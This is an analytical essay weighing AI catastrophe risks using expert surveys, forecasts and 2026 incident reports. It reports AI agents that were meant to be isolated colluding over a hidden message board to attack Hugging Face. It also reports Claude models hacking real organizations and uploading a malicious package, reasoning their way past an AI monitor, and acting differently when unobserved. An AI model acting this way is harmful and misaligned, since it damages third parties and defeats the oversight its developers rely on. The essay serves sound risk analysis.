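Publishing a model's intended goals does not teach anyone how to build it, so it largely avoids the conflict between restricting and spreading AI. Plan A would also make companies publish their training methods, which would help rivals catch up, as Kokotajlo wants. Someone who worries mainly about misuse could support publishing the goals but oppose publishing the methods.

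A published list of goals cannot reveal a secret loyalty or a goal an AI acquired by accident. The joint statement in Asterisk therefore also supports independent audits during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect outside risk assessments to reduce both takeover and misuse. They want safety tests to cover what a model's designers or thieves could do with it, as well as what ordinary users could.

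Narayanan and Kapoor, Barak, and the Centre for Future Generations all support stronger defenses against cyberattacks. These defenses would not remove a leader who had gained power legally. Barak proposes giving government watchdogs strong AI to address that danger.

Alignment research is harder to classify. Barak and both sides of the joint statement want more of it, and the Centre for Future Generations supports safety research in general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a massive increase in funding could also increase misuse, because it would pay for the methods that make AI easier to control. They want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use its method. Funders could reduce this conflict by asking for these assessments and by favoring robustness research.

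None of these measures does much about gradual disempowerment, which even perfectly obedient AI could cause. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that preventing it requires people to coordinate so that competition does not push them into handing over too much control. Slowing the race would help, and they expect it would also reduce the risk of takeover and misuse. Barak is less sure, because companies that could not release new models might compete even harder to sell the ones they already had.

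## What experts say when asked to compare the risks

Policymakers need some idea of how large each danger is to judge whether a remedy that reduces one but increases another would prevent more harm than it adds. Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first and Barak expects a mixture of causes, but these are individual opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. On average, the experts considered misaligned AI about as likely to cause a catastrophe as concentration of power, and somewhat less likely than AI-assisted attacks.

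Their answers do not give a probability share for misaligned AI. A smaller 2020 survey did ask for shares, and the typical respondent gave misaligned AI about half, though individual answers varied enormously.

### Three rounds of questions

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and explained their ratings. In October, and again in November, they saw how others had answered and why. Sharing answers and reasons removes some disagreements that come from misread definitions, and anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

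To take part, people needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial companies. Many panelists co-authored the paper, and its author list includes people from the Centre for Future Generations and MIRI. The survey is therefore not a fully independent check on those groups' views.

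For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to base the level on the most severe harm if a risk could cause several kinds.

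The experts answered under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### Misalignment beside the other leading risks

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The table compares misalignment with four of the risks they considered most severe.

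| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Panelists with expertise in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" are what earlier sections call race dynamics. Saeri and colleagues report that the figure for misalignment fell 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies that it started at about 17%.

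The order of the five is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for four of them all include 17%. These intervals reflect how much each average could vary with a different sample of experts. They run from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization, and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics.

Misalignment looks less alarming in the study's main ranking, which uses average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that each level of harm has a value from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and a risk's score is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. They included false information, although experts gave it only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but did not include misalignment.

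Two different kinds of risk can have the same average score. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one that is equally likely to do almost nothing or cause a catastrophe. Someone who expects misaligned AI either to stay harmless or to take over the world would therefore give it a moderate score. The probability of a catastrophe is more useful to a reader concerned with the worst outcomes.

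Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, but everyone could name up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 18% for misalignment. That figure is less certain than the others because the article wrongly names fraud and scams as the leading concern. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received about 12.5%.

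### Why experts disagreed about misalignment

Experts differed most over how likely catastrophes are. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record, whereas experts assessing cybercrime can at least start from past losses.

The panelists explained their disagreement in written comments. One expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. In this panelist's view, a misaligned system could then carry out a long attack on power grids or other critical systems, and its developers might not notice the misalignment in time. The panelist considered such a catastrophe quite likely without new safety measures. METR's measurements make the forecast of AI's abilities seem more plausible, though they use a lower standard than reliable completion.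 The forecast does not cover whether the systems will be misaligned.

Another panelist expected many specialized systems, each pursuing a narrow goal such as maximizing profit or managing a power grid. Their faults would cause plenty of economic and social damage but would be less likely to end in a single disaster. The panelist wrote that the outcome with one superintelligence would be closer to all or nothing.

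Some doubted that AI has goals and blamed any harm on the human values built into it. A third panelist replied that a system can act against its users' wishes without having goals in the human sense. For example, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a company's live database while working on a task. The damage was small, but the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records could cause chaos. An AI system trying to solve a legitimate problem in a biology laboratory might create a dangerous virus.

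This dispute is partly about definitions. People who use "misalignment" only for an AI that pursues its own goals will give it a lower probability than people who also count the database accident, even if both groups expect the same events.

### What the mitigations change

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' risk estimates fell by nearly half for misalignment, about two fifths for power centralization, and more than half for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

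The panelists' comments give only limited support for concluding that misalignment is easier to fix than concentration of power. They did give a reason to expect power centralization to persist, which is that the companies developing AI are also in the best position to profit from it. One panelist thought race dynamics would be fairly easy to reduce within an industry. For example, AI developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another's safety standards. The panelist was less confident about races between countries.

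But some panelists had little faith in the available measures against misalignment. One expected them to reduce the risk only slightly, and another pointed out that researchers have no unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. The final figures for misalignment and power centralization also differ by only two points, which is small compared with their uncertainty.

The survey left "pragmatic" largely undefined, so one expert may have imagined voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the risks with larger reductions may be easier to reduce, may already have work under way to address them, or may have had more room to fall because they started higher. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The experts also did not judge which specific measures would work, so the 9% is weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

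### One disaster under several headings

If a company rushed out a model with hidden goals and the model hacked into power grids and shut them down across a continent, experts on misalignment, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and governance failure could each count the disaster in their own category.

The definitions make this kind of overlap unavoidable. "Dangerous capabilities" explicitly covers harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems and by systems that simply fail. Part of its 21.5% therefore belongs to misaligned AI, but nobody asked the experts how much. The category also includes human warfare, and one panelist placed casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine there. An attack with a biological weapon built with AI's help would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

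The risk from competitive dynamics overlaps with other risks because most of its harm comes through them. One panelist raised their rating after reading comments that traced severe disasters to companies cutting corners on safety. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, partly because it leads to racing and unsafe releases.

The table's five figures for business as usual are separate probabilities. They add up to about 94%, so if they were shares of one total, almost nothing would be left for the other 19 risks. They also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is. For 18 risks with a 10% chance each, that probability would be about 85% if the risks were completely independent and 10% if they all described the same possible disaster. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

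Different people also rated different risks. People often choose to study what worries them, so the 125 panelists with expertise in misalignment may worry about it more than other experts do. The same could be true of the 80 specialists in power centralization. If every group exaggerated its own risk equally, the ranking would still be right, but the ratings can't show whether they did. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because all the experts could choose from the full list. It still splits the votes of experts who fear a deceptive, highly capable AI, because that fear fits under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

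### A million deaths or $100 billion

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened by reporting a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". This opening is misleading because an event that killed nobody could count toward that estimate if it cost more than $100 billion. The article gives the full definition further down.

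Economic harm can reach that threshold in undramatic ways. One panelist, quoted by PPC Land, observed that if 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, enough for the "substantial" level. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion in a year, the threshold for a catastrophe. Someone could expect losses on this scale and still expect AI to make society richer overall.

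This helps explain why the figures after mitigations were higher for environmental harm (12%) and inequality (11%) than for misalignment. It does not mean that the experts considered data centers' electricity use a greater threat to human survival than misaligned AI. Only 34 panelists had expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the risks.

The top level is also very wide, starting at a million deaths and including human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harms they placed at the same level may not be equally bad. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might be closer to being as bad as 100 million deaths than one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after experts in a trial pointed out that some existing damage exceeded that amount.

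Two risks can have the same probability of catastrophe even if one is mostly a risk of expensive accidents and the other mostly a risk of extinction. The 17% for misalignment could come mostly from either kind of outcome. The ratings also cover only five years. In the Centre for Future Generations' Loss of Control ending, the AI systems don't reveal themselves until early 2032, so an expert who considered that story certain could still have given misalignment a low rating.

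### Much lower figures from forecasting tournaments

Participants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of the same clearly defined events, and organizers can later check the forecasts whose deadlines have passed. They have given probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their broader definition. One of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while their study required one million or a large enough loss of another kind. This must explain some of the gap, since far more events would meet their definition. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the platform question they cite is about an AI disaster that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is far fewer deaths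 than their study required, though a larger financial loss, so the agreement supports their results less than it seems to.

The choice of participants probably matters as well. The Delphi panelists are specialists in AI risks and were not selected for accurate predictions. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. But accurate forecasts about ordinary events are limited evidence of skill at judging something that has never happened.

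The tournament estimates are little help in comparing causes. According to Saeri and colleagues, earlier surveys usually asked about the danger from AI as a whole, and few compared misuse, malfunctions and other risks systematically. A forecaster could accept the tournaments' low totals and still believe that misaligned AI accounts for most of the danger.

### The 2020 survey that asked for shares

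In August 2020, three researchers sent a survey to 135 prominent people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary in 2021. Respondents had to imagine that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then divided the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other":

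- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- *Influence-seeking AI*: training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose control once the systems are capable enough.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
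- *War*: developments in AI make a war between humans worse or more likely, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- *Misuse*: people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", which suggests that no scenario stood out. The median respondent still gave a combined 50% to the three in which misaligned AI is central: superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals. Of the figures in these surveys, this is the closest to a probability share for misaligned AI.

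The 50% is consistent with the separate medians for the three scenarios, which sum to at most 37.5%, because medians do not have to add up. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 5%, but each person's total is 70%. Many of the survey's respondents similarly favored some scenarios and nearly dismissed others.

Of the respondents, 64% gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

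About 69% of respondents said they now considered the superintelligence scenario, the most familiar one, less likely than they had in their first year in the field. This does not necessarily mean that they had become less worried about misaligned AI. They may have shifted some of the probability to the other two scenarios in which it is central, or decided that a different kind of disaster would probably happen first.

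The results have several weaknesses as evidence about today's risks. The researchers approached organizations that work on AI safety and governance, including MIRI, whose staff are likely to take misaligned AI seriously. They later acknowledged that the scenarios were not always mutually exclusive. Their definition of an AI catastrophe was also so broad that, as one reader pointed out, it could include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time.

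The options also omit distinctions that matter more now. A seizure of power by a company's chief executive would presumably count as misuse, along with terrorism. Gradual disempowerment by obedient AI has no obvious place except "other", the option with the highest median. Respondents who described their "other" scenarios mostly described ones that nobody had yet written up publicly.

### Individuals who published their own breakdowns

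Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, published personal estimates in April 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That total included 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. AI takeover made up just under half of the total, close to the median in the 2020 survey. He presented the numbers as best guesses, not as the output of a model.

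A commenter on LessWrong reversed the order, putting disempowerment or extreme concentration of power near 40% and scheming AI at 20%. The two breakdowns may differ less than they appear to. If people gradually handed control to AI systems that served them badly, one forecaster might call the result a takeover and another disempowerment. Scheming is also only one form of misalignment, so the commenter's 20% does not cover the subtle kind that Davidson describes.

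## What has been observed so far about each driver

The Delphi panel gave its final answers in November 2025. Over the following year, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, and AI began to measurably speed up AI research at one leading company. Most of the new evidence concerns misaligned AI and the pace of progress, with less about jobs and concentration of power. Some of the evidence fits several scenarios equally well.

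### Models that broke into real systems

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test worked together. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor studied what the models had done. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They coordinated the attack for days on an unapproved message board and achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone.

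The copies here helped each other break the rules, which is some evidence against Barak's hope that copies of a model can monitor one another. It does not show that a copy assigned to report misconduct would have joined in. The agents were still trying to do well on their test, which fits his idea of bounded misalignment.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026, Anthropic checked its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The company later found a fourth incident. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

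Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. In September 2026 it withdrew that explanation and identified two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

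In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. But when researchers reran it from various points in the log and made the surroundings look more real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

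Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these cases look more like the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect than like Agent-4's plot. Two details are less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. An AI monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Oversight can evidently fail even if a model doesn't plan to deceive anyone.

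In a separate case, the model had internet access by design, not through a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 that access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. By contrast, a search of 481 million of Anthropic's own logs found only the four known incidents. But only 9.2 million of those logs showed enough sign of internet access for a closer check, and presumably few of those also involved an order to hack something, so the low count is less reassuring than it looks.

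Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the later models took the action only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

The incidents support the part of *AI 2027* in which training produces systems that care about success and treat rules as obstacles. They don't test its central assumption, that the systems have a hidden long-term goal. They also resemble the Nova incident in the Centre for Future Generations' *Diplomacy*, where a limited theft by an AI alarms people enough that they change course. In August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

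### A risk that is low because the models are limited

Anthropic publishes reports on the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

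The reason matters more here than the rating. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model to attempt something terrible and to succeed:

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(success if it tries)

With invented numbers, a 2% chance of an attempt and a 1% chance of success give a risk of 0.02%. If better models had a 50% chance of success, the risk would be 1%, or 50 times as high, even if alignment were no worse. METR agreed that the risk is low mainly because current models are unlikely to succeed, and that reason weakens with every new generation unless alignment and monitoring improve at least as fast. More capable models would not automatically undo a conclusion based on the models being trustworthy or on monitors stopping them.

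The risk from misaligned AI can rise without its share of the total risk rising, because more capable models also help criminals and would-be dictators. But people can already do harm with the help of today's AI, whereas an AI that took power for itself would have to do nearly everything on its own. Further progress should therefore increase the risk of AI takeover, which is now close to zero, more than the risk of human misuse.

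### Misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. This evidence is firmer than that for any other driver because real people with harmful aims carried out the operations. But it covers only what one company caught on its own service, so it leaves out the attacks the company missed and everything people do with downloaded models.

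In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The conditions favored the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that this ability has grown quickly, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a defended network.

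Outside the laboratory, the damage has so far been modest. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) describes a wave of hacks, with most of the important ones carried out by people testing security, including a team that got into Anthropic's internal messaging system. Mowshowitz does not expect this luck to last. For now, the record fits Barak's view that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, but it fits equally well with the possibility that serious attackers have not yet caught up. Decentralised Mayhem, the Centre's story of hackers with uncensored models, is plausible as long as the second explanation is true.

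The risk from biological weapons is especially uncertain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to use them for weapons. But Anthropic left the relevant filters off for 133 million conversations with contractors, from May 2025 to April 2026 according to The Next Web. No known attack resulted, so there is no past rate from which to estimate the chance of a future one.

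Hacking skills like GPT-6 Astra's would serve a criminal, a government or an escaped AI, so AISI's result counts toward more than one driver.

### Who controls the leading labs

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who controls one leading company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that ordinary shareholders get almost no control. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects a majority of the board. On nearly everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The co-founders can give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

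A small group thus has lasting legal control over one of the most capable AI developers. This is closer to Silicon Blackmail, in which a few companies dictate terms, than to Kastner's story, in which one man rules alone. The seven founders can disagree, and the trust can appoint directors who oppose them, although its powers can be amended. But voting rights matter little to a plot like the one Kastner describes, because his executive never asks shareholders for permission. He needs access to a model's training and a way to keep others from inspecting it. The filing is also not evidence about whether a president would turn AI against opponents.

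Companies can also gain power by keeping their best models to themselves. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The company judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, though worse at some things. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader on a new index of model ability, but the public could not use it at the time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies can run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user. If so, insiders' advantage over the public may come more from computing power than from better models.

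*AI 2027* assumes such a gap, and its existence is evidence for the scenario. But the gap so far is smaller than the scenario assumes, since a slightly better model is far less capable than Agent-4.

Political influence is easier to observe. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz summarizes, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft law that would have overridden significant parts of state AI regulation. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Drafting laws in one's own interest is ordinary lobbying, so it fits the view of AI as normal technology as well as it fits any darker scenario.

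### Jobs

Call centers are a natural place to look for job losses from AI, because chatbots do much of the same work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reports that call center employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left call centers found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

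By contrast, the industry association in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, says that member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Both findings can be true, because work can move to a cheaper country while the world total falls, and the association also counts companies that do other office work for foreign clients. Still, the Philippine figures make it harder to blame the whole decline on AI, since a chatbot that could replace an agent in Ohio could also replace one in Manila.

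A fall of about 5% in nearly three years, in one of the most exposed occupations, fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It also resembles the early part of *The Agent Economy*. It offers little support so far for the later stages of gradual disempowerment, in which governments stop depending on workers, though that scenario would also begin with small losses in a few occupations. None of these figures involve misaligned AI.

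AI companies are changing faster. Calvin lists the claim that Claude now "leads" 26% of the tasks in AI development at Anthropic. Kokotajlo complained to 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and said the world would be much better off if they automated those last. The change would barely show up in national employment statistics because so few people do this work.

### The pace of progress

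Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, so another year on the same trend would bring them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

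A computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR also tested judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good research depends mainly on such judgment, progress could slow once AI has automated the parts that are easy to check. Alignment research would slow the most because it is especially hard to check.

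The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still be explained as steady progress with one jump, but that this explanation is hard to maintain given the internal models. He puts the result several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

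Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The secrecy fits *AI 2027*, but OpenBrain, the AI company in that scenario, never lets independent evaluators see nearly as much as METR saw.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)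 found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed it, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Forecasters reacted quickly. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the acceleration at Anthropic, so their forecast adds little independent evidence to METR's estimate.

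### Steps toward slowing down

Despite the race, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

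These steps are a sacrifice for a company in a close race, but they may delay dangerous capabilities only briefly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the median delay will be two to three days.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and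 is easy to game, but he offered to work on it with OpenAI.

Cotra pointed out in September that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Companies that agree to wait until a model is safe would still need a way to tell when it is.

The companies' other conduct points toward a race. Calvin lists deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei calls the deals ordinary business and says that the policy needed flexibility. Anthropic has also said that "you can't do safety from second place", which is very close to the reasoning of OpenBrain's committee in *Race*. The story did not predict the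 voluntary delays, which support Ngo's view that leaders may become cautious without a treaty. It is still unknown whether caution survives when a rival pulls ahead.

### How shorter timelines change the weights

Misaligned AI gains the most weight if AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027 or 2028. Researchers would have less time to find faults. METR based its October judgment on AI's limited capabilities, and those limits would soon be gone. Even at the current pace, Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to reveal how reckless Mythos 5 was.

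Faster AI progress would also make it easier to concentrate power. If progress doubled in speed, a company that kept its best model to itself for three months would get as far ahead of the public as it previously would have in six. Voters, courts and legislatures would still work at the same speed, so a small group seeking power would meet less resistance.

The effect on misuse is mixed. Hospitals and power companies take years to replace weak computer systems, and early detection of new viruses takes time to build, so attackers would have more opportunities in the short run. But humans with AI tools would also be the most dangerous actors for a shorter period, so misuse could lose part of its share even as attacks became more common.

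Job loss and gradual disempowerment become less likely to cause the first catastrophe. A government that would take 15 years to become dependent on taxing AI instead of wages could not reach that point before 2028. Unemployment could still rise suddenly once AI surpassed human experts, and obedient AI could still leave most people without influence afterwards. Both dangers would then depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

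A country would be more tempted to go to war if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within months, although governments may not notice in time to act. Fast change would also give negotiators less time to work out the kind of inspections Plan A requires. Barak's "hot mess" scenario requires several problems to build up and worsen one another, which usually takes years, but very fast change could cause them all at once.

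All of these shifts depend on progress in checkable work carrying over to work that requires judgment. If models remain poor at choosing what to research, timelines lengthen again, and slower dangers such as job loss and dependence on a few companies regain much of their weight.

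## How a forecaster can weigh the alternatives

A forecaster who agrees that faster progress adds to the weight of misaligned AI still has to decide how much. The reasoning takes six steps. The worked examples use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, except for one published range in step 3.

### Step 1: compare classes of outcome

*AI 2027* describes one way in which misaligned AI could take over. The class "misaligned AI takes power from humans" contains that story and every other story with the same result, so the class must be at least as probable as the story. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

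P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a story can therefore never make it more probable, but it can make the story feel more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a series of experiments. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported average estimates of 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, even though an earthquake is only one possible cause of a flood.

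Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that because each group saw only one of the two versions, nobody had a reason to take "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion.

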